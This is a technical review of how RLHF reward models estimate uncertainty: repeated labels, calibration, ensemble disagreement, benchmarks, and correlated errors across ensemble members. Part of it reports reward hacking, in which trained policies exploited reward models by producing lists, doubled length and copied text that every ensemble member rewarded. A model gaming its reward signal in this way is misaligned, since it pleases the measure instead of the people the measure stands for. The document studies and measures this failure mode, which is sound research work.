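*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show why one label per image is not enough to tell ambiguous images from a model's ignorance. In the example, a model gives each X-ray in a large group a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every image is ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model cannot tell which. With one doctor's opinion on each image, both cases produce equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels.

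A second, independent opinion distinguishes a noisy comparison from an unfamiliar one. For example, two doctors reading the same images disagree on half of them if all the images are ambiguous, and always agree if every image has a clear answer.

The same calculation works for coins. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. If each coin has its own unknown bias, and all biases are equally common, two tosses of the same coin match two thirds of the time. In general, if p̄ is the average probability of heads and V is the variance of that probability from coin to coin,

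chance of a match = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2V.

For the coins of unknown bias, V = (2/3 − 1/2)/2 = 1/12, which is exactly the variance of a uniform distribution.

A developer could take 1,000 comparisons for which the reward model predicts 0.5 and ask two annotators to label each one. If the annotators agree on about 500, the comparisons are probably near-ties, as the model predicted. If they agree on about 667, V is about 0.083, so the true preference probabilities typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.29. The margin of error on the agreement rate is about 3 percentage points.

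Here, ignorance means the differences between comparisons that the model treats alike. Reducing it may require better inputs or a larger network, so a high V does not guarantee that more labels of the same kind would help.

### Predicting pairs of labels

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to make this calculation for each input. The model predicts two independent labels together, and the researchers check how much its prediction for the second label changes when it sees the first. They compare this to a student copying an answer, which helps only if the student didn't already know it.

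For a label y, the estimated variance is

V = P(first label is y) × [P(second is y, given that the first is y) − P(first is y)].

A model that assumes a coin is fair predicts a 0.5 chance of heads on the second toss regardless of the first, so V is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to every possible bias raises its prediction from 0.5 to 2/3 after a first toss of heads, so V = 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.5) = 1/12. A preference model of this kind would predict the chances that both annotators choose A, both choose B, or they split.

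Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared error of its single-label predictions. This also gives a wide confidence interval. If V is 0.0025, the true probability is within 0.22 of the prediction in at least 95% of cases.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. That many labels let them compare each prediction with the distribution of people's answers. All the methods trained on the same labels, but the ordinary ones treated the two labels for an image as separate examples. The table gives each method's predicted variance and actual squared error, both summed over the possible labels. For the harder task, they added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

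| Method | Predicted, standard task | Actual, standard task | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, improved network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's disagreement was almost four times too small on the standard task. On the harder task, its error nearly tripled but its disagreement did not change, so the disagreement was more than ten times too small. Pair prediction came much closer, particularly with a network designed to give better uncertainty estimates. Since all the methods had the same labels, the improvement came from keeping each image's two labels together.

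Even with pair prediction, the networks sometimes overfitted the small dataset and estimated negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage them. Reward models also tend to memorise their training labels, so they would probably have the same problem.

Developers can also use pairs of labels to check an existing ensemble, without retraining it. Write y₁ and y₂ for two labels of the same comparison, each 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise, and p̂ for the ensemble's prediction. If the labels are independent and the true probability is p, the average of

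(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

is (p − p̂)², the squared error of the prediction. For example, if p̂ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the product is 0.25 when the labels agree, which happens 82% of the time, and −0.25 when they don't. The average is 0.16, or 0.4². With only one label, the average of (y₁ − p̂)² also includes the noise p(1 − p), and there is no way to remove it without knowing p.

Johnson and colleagues use this product to correct uncertainty estimates. They divide it by the model's estimated variance for each item in a held-out set and average the results. An average of 4 would mean the estimated variances were about four times too small overall. The resulting confidence intervals do not depend on any assumption about how people choose. However, one correction factor cannot fix an ensemble that underestimates uncertainty on some subjects and overestimates it on others.

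### A guarantee for noise estimates

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of labels. They start with a model that predicts a distribution of probabilities for each input, as an ensemble does, and group the inputs that receive the same prediction. The model has higher-order calibration if the true probabilities in each group follow the predicted distribution. For instance, if half the members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, half of the comparisons in that group should have a true preference probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.9.

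If a model meets this condition, its noise estimate equals the average true noise in the group, and its ignorance estimate equals the average divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. This holds for the usual entropy split and other versions of it. Ahdritz and colleagues make no assumptions about the data, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantees require that the model can represent the true pattern.

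The guarantee applies only to groups of comparisons. A model that put every comparison in one group and predicted the overall range of preference probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which comparisons to trust. Developers therefore need a model that also separates comparisons well.

Researchers can calibrate an existing model by sorting its predictions into groups, collecting several labels for each item in a calibration set, and replacing each group's predicted distribution with the observed vote shares. Two labels per item are enough for the variance formula, because the share of split votes estimates the average of 2p(1 − p), which is twice the noise. The entropy formula needs more labels. When recovering the whole distribution of yes-or-no probabilities with k labels per item, the average error is guaranteed to be at most 1/(2√k), even with unlimited items,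 which is 0.1 for 25 labels.

On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues calibrated an image classifier with half the photographs and tested it on the other half. Their noise estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show familiar objects from unusual angles or in close-up, which people could still identify easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurred or ambiguous, and annotators disagreed about them.

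Neither group of researchers tested preference comparisons, though the mathematics applies to them directly. The guarantees cover comparisons like those in the calibration set, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards outputs that may be very different. Developers would have to collect new repeated labels for those outputs.

### When are two labels independent?

All these methods assume that the labels for a comparison are independent draws from the same population of annotators. Suppose half of all annotators always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones. Two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time, so V is correctly zero for a prediction of 0.5. If both labels for a comparison always come from the same half, they always agree and V is 0.25. This value would indicate the greatest possible ignorance, even though the prediction is exactly right for a randomly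 chosen annotator.

This can happen by accident if a company sends each batch of comparisons to one team. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models a related problem, in which similar experts share a source of randomness and so tend to make the same choices. It introduces a method for finding groups of similar experts and applies it to 20,426 predictions about 1,560 images. The method requires a record of which expert made each prediction.

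Filtering also destroys the independence of the annotations. HelpSteer2 has several annotations for each comparison, but the ones that remain after filtering always agree. A developer who applied the agreement formula to them would conclude that there was no noise and that all the uncertainty came from ignorance. The formula requires the original annotations, including those that conflict.

A developer can draw 25 independent labels for the same comparison from one AI model at little cost, but they show how much that model's judgements vary, not how much people disagree.

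Even independent labels are not enough to distinguish every kind of noise if they are anonymous, because a second label from the same annotator provides different information from a label by someone else. The table shows how often two labels would agree in three situations where the reward model predicts 0.5, assuming annotators don't remember their earlier answers.

| Situation | Two different annotators | Same annotator, asked twice |
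|---|---|---|
| Every annotator is undecided | 50% | 50% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 100% |
| Each comparison has a clear answer that the model cannot predict | 100% | 100% |

Labels from different people can distinguish a noisy comparison from one that is merely unfamiliar to the reward model, but only repeated labels from the same person can show whether the noise comes from people who disagree with each other or from people who are each undecided. The difference matters because a developer could give different responses to different users if they disagree, which wouldn't help if everyone were undecided. Annotators who click at random also look undecided, but comparisons with obvious answers can identify them.

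### Using information about annotators

If a dataset records who gave each label, a reward model can use annotators' characteristics to explain some of the noise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares the same rewards but follows them with different consistency. The probability of choosing A is

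σ(c(x) × Δ),

where x describes the annotator, Δ is the reward gap, and c(x) is a scale that the model learns. For a gap of 2, an annotator with a scale of 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and one with a scale of 0.5 does so 73% of the time. A negative scale means that the annotator tends to choose the worse response.

The data alone cannot determine both the scales and the rewards, because doubling every scale and halving every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore fix one part of the scale in advance. They then update the rewards and the scales in turn, and calculate confidence intervals for both.

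The intervals account for how informative each annotator is. Near a tie, a label from someone with a scale of 0.5 carries a quarter as much information about the reward gap as a label from someone with a scale of 1. The reward intervals are also wider because the scales are estimated. The model therefore represents noise through the scale and ignorance through the interval's width, without an ensemble.

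Liu and colleagues applied it to PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and described each annotator by characteristics such as age, education, religion and familiarity with language models. Compared with the baseline group, the scale was 0.28 higher for annotators aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for those unsure whether they had used one directly.

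Liu and colleagues interpret a higher scale as greater rationality, but the model cannot separate consistency from taste. It allows only one set of rewards, so a group whose preferences differ from the majority's will seem inconsistent even if its members always agree with one another. If 80% of people prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, the best fit could give the minority a negative scale, which would represent a legitimate preference as a tendency to choose badly.

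Liu and colleagues counted two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472 as tied because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. They calculated the interval by adding the variances of the two rewards, because different language models had written the reviews. But both rewards come from the same estimated weights, so their errors are related even if the reviews are not, and the calculation ignores this. If two responses had identical internal representations, their rewards would be equal whatever the weights, yet the calculation would still give a wide interval.

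The intervals for the scales may be too narrow. The interval for ages 55 to 64 is only 0.277 to 0.289, but its calculation relies on the model being correct and everyone sharing the same rewards. Each PRISM comparison in this analysis has only one person's judgement, so developers cannot use repeated labels to check whether people with lower scales are less consistent or want different things.

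## Does disagreement show where a reward model is wrong?

Testing whether an ensemble disagrees most where its predictions are wrong requires the true preference probabilities, which one label per pair doesn't reveal. In 2022 Gleave and Irving replaced the annotators with a model whose preference probabilities they knew. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the design remains the cleanest test of a reward-model ensemble against known noise.

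### An artificial annotator

The experiment used pairs of automatically written summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, with 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. The researchers first trained a model, which they called the oracle, on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew new labels from those predictions. If the oracle gave summary A a 0.7 chance of being preferred, they labeled A as preferred with probability 0.7. They trained ensembles on part of the relabeled data and measured the error on each comparison as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted probabilities and the oracle's, so label noise did not count as error.

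They then ranked the comparisons by error and by the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found. At best, then, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Larger networks did slightly better, across sizes from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

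Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the error, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose each error is drawn from its own Gaussian distribution, and the ensemble estimates the standard deviation exactly. If about two thirds of the standard deviations are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical value, the rank correlation is only about 0.45. If the same share are within a factor of 2.7, it is about 0.69. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore not as poor a result as "13%" suggests, but how much better an ensemble could have done depends on how widely the true uncertainty varied, which is unknown.

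Gleave and Irving suspected that fine-tuning made the members too similar. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each network stays close to its pretrained starting point, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, and Eisenstein and colleagues later got better results from reward models with different pretraining seeds.

They also extrapolated from their results that thousands of members might be enough, which seems optimistic. By the formula from Hahami and colleagues, the relative error of a variance estimate is 100% with three members and 22% with 42, so most of the random error was already gone with 42. Adding more members of the same kind would make the estimate of their disagreement more precise, but it wouldn't make the members differ more from each other.

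### Choosing 4,096 comparisons

The oracle experiment was a follow-up to a disappointing test of active learning. Gleave and Irving let an ensemble with 417 million parameters per member choose 4,096 comparisons from the Reddit training data. For each choice, they drew 16 candidates at random and revealed the human label for one of them. They compared four ways to choose it:

- at random;
- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5;
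- the comparison with the largest variance between members' probabilities;
- Thompson sampling, which picks a random member and takes the comparison with the highest reward according to that member.

Over five training seeds, no rule gave significantly better accuracy than random choice. The result was the same on a separate set of news summaries.

The second rule's failure had a good explanation. The noise in these comparisons was large and varied widely, so predictions near 0.5 often indicated near-ties, and another label for a near-tie is mostly noise. Choosing by variance was supposed to avoid this problem, but it didn't help either. There were three possible causes: the variance was a poor measure of ignorance, it was a poor rule for choosing which comparisons to label, or the comparisons were all roughly equally informative.

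The weak correlation in the oracle experiment supports the first cause. Gleave and Irving doubted that the second was the whole explanation, because Christiano and colleagues had succeeded with a similar rule on simulated robots and Atari games. The third remains possible, since summarisation is a narrow task and randomly chosen pairs may already cover it well. Gleave and Irving also noted that the ensemble could choose only from existing pairs, and that newly written summaries might have been more informative. Some later methods did beat random selection.

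### Why a calibrated average is not enough

The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated. When Gleave and Irving sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, the share that matched the human labels was close to the predicted probability in each bin. Calibration improved with larger models and more data. Even the largest model matched only 64.8% of the test labels. A calibrated model with that accuracy has an average confidence of about 65%, and the 35-point shortfall from full confidence could come from noisy labels or from gaps in what the model learned.

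*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives an extreme example of a perfectly calibrated language model, one that ignores its input and always predicts each word's overall frequency. A reward model that gives every output the same reward has also learned nothing, yet its calibration error is zero. It predicts a 0.5 probability that the first output in any pair is preferred, and exactly half the labels favour the first output if each pair is counted once in each order.

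They show that a calibrated model's average entropy equals the true noise plus the information in the input that the model does not use. Calibration alone does not determine how much of the entropy comes from each source.

Disagreement doesn't provide the missing part either, because of how averaging works. Suppose the true probability that annotators prefer A is 0.9, and two members predict 0.5 and 0.7. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The ensemble's average prediction is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is exactly the variance of the two predictions. This always holds:

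average squared error of the members = disagreement + squared error of the ensemble.

Disagreement is therefore the error that averaging removes, but a developer wants to know about the error that remains. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the first visible and the second invisible. They use the equivalent formula for logarithmic loss, in which the ensemble averages log probabilities. For a Bradley-Terry ensemble, that is the same as averaging the members' rewards.

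Disagreement can still be useful if both parts tend to be large on the same comparisons, which the oracle experiment tested. Good calibration is not evidence that they are, because replacing every member's prediction with the ensemble's average would remove all disagreement without changing the ensemble's calibration.

### The RewardUQ benchmark

Many researchers adopted one uncertainty method without checking it against others. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), for instance, found that ten identically trained reward models disagreed on benchmark pairs, but this doesn't establish that disagreement shows where a reward model is wrong. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods so far.

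It covers four methods. The first trains 20 small heads on a frozen language model, and the second trains eight low-rank adapters. The third applies Monte Carlo dropout to a policy trained with DPO, whose output probabilities imply a reward. This method switches off random parts of the network's final representation 20 times and measures how much the implied reward changes. The fourth calculates the uncertainty of a single linear head directly.

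The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 data (273,000). They started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, because these methods needed more computation. All final scores come from RewardBench.

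*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the two outputs' reward intervals, each the mean plus or minus β times the uncertainty, don't overlap. For example, intervals of 0.9 to 2.1 for A and −0.2 to 0.6 for B make a confident prediction for A. If the label also favours A, the prediction is confident and true, and otherwise it is confident and false. The ranking score is

CT/(w + α(1 − w)) − CF/((1 − w) + αw),

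where CT and CF are the shares of all comparisons that are confident and true or confident and false, and w is the accuracy. The researchers set α to 0.2. At 0 the score would ignore how accurate the model is overall, and at 1 it would simply be CT minus CF.

No method was consistently best. The starting model mattered most, and using networks already tuned as reward models improved both accuracy and the share of confident, correct predictions. This makes the uncertainty estimates harder to interpret, because heads on a Skywork model all inherit whatever the network learned from 26 million pairs, and their disagreement reflects only what they learned afterwards.

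In the appendix's calibration results, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies stayed below 0.10 in most settings. The corresponding error for the intervals was usually below 0.04, but rose sharply for small heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute this increase to overfitting. As models grew, the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose.

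### Intervals that are too wide or too narrow

The calibration error for intervals does not penalize intervals for being too wide. *RewardUQ* converts the reward intervals into lower and upper bounds on each preference probability, sorts the bounds into bins, and counts an error only where the observed frequency falls outside them. A model that gave bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would therefore have an error of zero.

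Intervals that are too narrow can also pass, because the test uses the average of each bin. Suppose a model gives 1,000 comparisons the same interval, 0.45 to 0.55. If the true probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half, the observed frequency is 0.5, so the interval error is zero even though none of the intervals contains the true probability.

The ranking score penalises wide intervals, since a model whose intervals all overlap scores zero. But it can favour overconfident models. The table applies it to three models that each get 100 comparisons right and 10 wrong. The first two come from an example in the appendix, which shows that they tie at α = 0.

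| Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 0.33 |
| 70 of 100 | 5 of 10 | 0.52 |
| 100 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |

The last model gets the highest score even though its intervals have zero width, which makes it an ordinary reward model with no uncertainty estimate. The first model gets the lowest score, although it flags eight of its ten errors. The comparison between methods also depends on β, which was 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the linear head. A larger β makes more intervals overlap without changing which predictions are the most uncertain.

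Label noise causes a different distortion. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of labels that 60% of people prefer A to B. It estimates the reward gap precisely, at 0.405, the intervals don't overlap, and its prediction is as good as any could be. But 40% of labels will favour B, and each of those counts as a confident error. In the example above, a confident error lowers the score 3.4 times as much as a confident correct prediction raises it, so confidence improves the score only on groups of comparisons where fewer than about 23% of labels contradict the model. The model would score higher with wider intervals, even though these would misrepresent the well-estimated 60–40 split as uncertain.

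*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) also objects to scoring classifiers on single labels, because doing so penalises justified uncertainty about ambiguous items. In its experiments, training on the full distribution of annotators' answers made the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy 61% stronger on average. Scoring on single labels probably distorts RewardBench results only slightly, because each pair has a designated better answer. But because RewardBench has few near-ties, it also can't be used to test whether an ensemble's disagreement comes from noisy labels rather than gaps in what its members have learned.

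### Disagreement against single labels

The same difficulty affects the most recent direct test, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026). The study trained five 1.5-billion-parameter preference models, each on a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. This gave the models more varied data than bootstrapping would, though all five started from the same pretrained network. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled the comparisons, including 37,614 that were held out.

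The ensemble's average prediction matched 75.7% of the held-out labels. When the researchers sorted comparisons by the variance of the members' probabilities, accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. They also tested two other measures of uncertainty, the average prediction's closeness to 0.5 and the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. For each measure, the table gives the chance that it is higher for a random error than for a random correct prediction, which would be 50% for a useless measure. It also gives the error rate among the 10% of comparisons ranked most uncertain by that measure.

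| Measure | Higher for an error | Errors in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average close to 0.5 | 70.7% | 47.5% |
| Variance between members | 67.0% | 40.6% |
| Mutual information | 65.4% | 39.7% |

The simplest measure, how close the members' average prediction is to 0.5, did best at detecting errors, though it doesn't require the members to disagree. This is weaker evidence against using disagreement than it seems, because some of those "errors" are only label noise. If two outputs are equally good and the model correctly predicts 0.5, half of the labels will contradict whichever output it puts slightly ahead. An average close to 0.5 will flag these cases, while a measure of only the model's ignorance should miss them.

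The falling accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems that disagreement shows where the reward model is wrong. The variance of a predicted probability p is roughly (p(1 − p))² times the variance of the underlying reward gap. If the members' reward gaps varied equally on every pair, the variance in probability would be almost eight times as large at 0.5 as at 0.9. Part of the fall in accuracy could therefore come from the average prediction alone. A fairer test would compare pairs with the same average prediction but different amounts of disagreement.

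In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the ratings in three datasets, then kept the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty. In all three datasets, an ordinary ensemble had a lower mean squared error on that half than on a half chosen at random. The error was 0.473 compared with 1.481 on UltraFeedback, 0.433 compared with 0.611 on HelpSteer, and 0.110 compared with 0.173 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

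The large improvement on UltraFeedback comes mostly from which answers the ensemble kept. Pan and colleagues also report the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, which rose only from 56% to 63%. Together, these figures imply that the variance of the ratings was about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the half the ensemble kept. The ensemble had selected answers with similar ratings, which are easy to predict. Pan and colleagues' own method, which predicts an interval for each rating and calibrates it on held-out data, had the lowest error on all three datasets. However, its intervals cover both noise in the ratings and the model's ignorance, so either could make an interval wide.

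### Disagreement against repeated labels

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested noise and ignorance separately, on text classification with data that recorded how annotators differed. Disagreement between the model's heads correlated with its errors at about 0.3, similar to the result for summaries. A separate output, trained on the annotators' differences, correlated with those differences at about 0.78. Disagreement between the heads could not replace it, and adding more heads did not change its accuracy.

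Similar tests are possible for reward models, because some preference datasets have several labels for each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets of this kind, with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also compares an ensemble with the observed split of votes, but it trains its eight reward models so that the share that scores response A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The models' disagreement is meant to represent differences between people, so it should be largest on evenly split pairs no matter how much data the ensemble has. Researchers could repeat the oracle experiment on real people by using the same labels with an ordinary ensemble.

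Formenti and colleagues did use repeated labels in a second experiment, though the labels came from the same AI model. They trained two language models to write pairs of answers, one to keep the ensemble's disagreement low and the other to raise it. For 1,600 of these pairs, they asked the AI labeller 11 times which answer was better and counted a reversal whenever the ensemble's average favoured the other answer.

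Reversals made up 29.7% of the pairs with high disagreement and 19.4% of all pairs. In nearly three quarters of the high-disagreement reversals, the labeller had chosen the same answer in more than 80% of its responses, so most of these were not near-ties. This is better evidence than the single-label results gave that disagreement can pick out real mistakes, at least as this labeller judged them.

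The researchers ran the same test on pairs that the two language models wrote before this training. The average variance between members was 0.0051 on those pairs, compared with 0.0139 afterwards, but reversals were much more common, at 34.3%. The models' earlier answers were probably closer in quality, so a small error was enough to reverse the order. Disagreement helped to rank pairs from the same source, but the source with nearly three times as much disagreement had far fewer mistakes. A developer who sets a disagreement threshold on one policy's outputs therefore can't assume that it will correspond to the same error rate after the policy changes.

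## Why do all members sometimes make the same mistake?

An ensemble's disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all its members make. If the true reward of an output is 0 and three members score it 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, they almost agree, yet each is wrong by about three points.

Members usually start from the same pretrained network, so they generalize in the same way to cases the labels don't cover and can make the same mistakes there. They also train on the same labels, so a bias in those labels affects them all. Finally, they all use the Bradley-Terry formula, which may be the wrong model of how people choose.

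### What averaging removes

Suppose each of K members makes errors with variance v, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of all K² variances and covariances, divided by K². K of these terms equal v and the other K(K − 1) equal ρv, so

variance of the average error = v × [1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K].

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance falls to v/K. Otherwise it can't fall below ρv, however many members there are. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) pairs this formula with one for the expected disagreement, v(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. The table applies both formulas to five members with v = 1.

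| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error | The same with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Disagreement and the error of the average always add up to 1 here. As the correlation rises, disagreement falls and the error grows, so the ensemble seems most certain when averaging has helped least. With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent members would, and adding more members can never reduce it further than two independent members would.

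*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar limit for accuracy. In its model, if each member alone picks the better output 84% of the time, five members with independent errors are together right 98.7% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members reach 90%, and an unlimited number reach only 92%.

Choosing the highest-scoring output makes the error that remains after averaging worse. Suppose 16 outputs are equally good and each model's errors follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v = 1. A single reward model overrates its highest-scoring output by 1.77 points on average. Averaging the scores of five members reduces this to 0.79 points if their errors are independent, but only to 1.37 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

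Afrin and Shihab also prove that developers cannot detect a shared error from the members' scores alone. If five members all give a long answer 3 points, the answer may be worth 3 points, or it may be worth 1 point, with every member overrating it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so developers need an outside measure of quality.

The reference scores used to measure members' errors contain errors too. If the reference scores an answer one point too low, even members that score it correctly will all seem to overrate it by a point. In an audit using five scoring models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four members were worth about 1.5 independent ones. But their reference was another learned model, whose own mistakes would make the members' errors look more alike. Two candidate reference models had a rank correlation with each other of 0.42 on maths word problems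 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the result could depend heavily on which one a researcher picks.

Maths problems avoid this difficulty because their answers can be checked. Afrin and Shihab had ensembles and single models choose among 32 attempted solutions. Ensembles of five picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

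### Testing the effect of pretraining

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of the shared error comes from pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

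The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and writing news summaries that agree with the article. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels of whether one text follows from another, rather than from preference comparisons.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for factual consistency, and the standard deviation across models was below one percentage point on all three tasks.

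The reward models differed much more when choosing the best of 16 outputs. At the largest size, two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same Reddit summary 40% of the time and the same helpful reply 44% of the time. For models with the same pretraining seed, the figures were 57% and 55%.

Some of these differences could be harmless, since the best few outputs may be almost equally good, so the rewards are more informative. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choice an average reward of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. A developer who varied only the fine-tuning seed would have seen less than half of the drop from 2.88 to 2.35.

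The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed, and used the members' average reward to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored that pick higher than an ordinary output from the starting policy.

| Task and size of each member | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
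|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more in every row. However, the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels, to judge the results for the largest members. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were still better on Reddit summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on helpfulness. Single models did significantly worse on both tasks.

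In reinforcement learning, different pretraining seeds helped most when the ensemble members were small and the KL penalty was weak. With the smallest models on the helpfulness task, lowering the penalty's strength τ from 0.05 to 0.025 led to overoptimisation in every policy tested. Reward according to the larger T5 model fell by different amounts: from 1.03 to −0.35 for the policy trained on a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with five pretraining seeds. With the largest models on Reddit summaries, the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally well at the weakest penalty.

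### Exploits that every member rewarded

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed to prevent five exploits, because their members agreed that these made outputs better:

- Helpful replies turned into lists. About half of the policy's replies had a list format after training, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied about twice as much text in a row from the original post.
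- News summaries became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers.

The exploits probably have different causes. Annotators preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries and slightly more copying, so the reward models learned a real pattern in the labels, and the policy then greatly exaggerated it. The news reward models scored summaries only on consistency with the article, and a short, vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common among the preferred and rejected replies. The members may have inherited a tendency to favour lists from pretraining.

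Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, suppose three members have learned to add 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 points for each extra word in a summary. For 100 extra words, they add 4, 5 and 6 points. The bonuses differ, but subtracting one standard deviation from their average still leaves 4 points for a summary that is far too long.

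### What members inherit from the pretrained network

Changing the pretraining seed leaves the architecture and the source of the training text the same. Later work compared reward models built on different companies' language models, which differ in much more than the seed.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every possible one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had tested two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest score to "Freedom".

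To test this, the researchers trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The Llama reward model ranked words about achievement higher, and the Gemma one ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. In runs with another dataset, reducing the difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still did not close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen.

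The result shows how ensemble members can agree without evidence for their shared answer. Ten members based on Llama would probably all favour "Freedom", and a developer might take their agreement as a sign that the preference data clearly supported that answer. However, neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake, and one-word answers are a narrow test.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also inherited a slight preference for text written by their own base model or its relatives, regardless of which preference data they were trained on. If a developer builds both the policy and every ensemble member from one model family, all the members may therefore overrate the policy's outputs.

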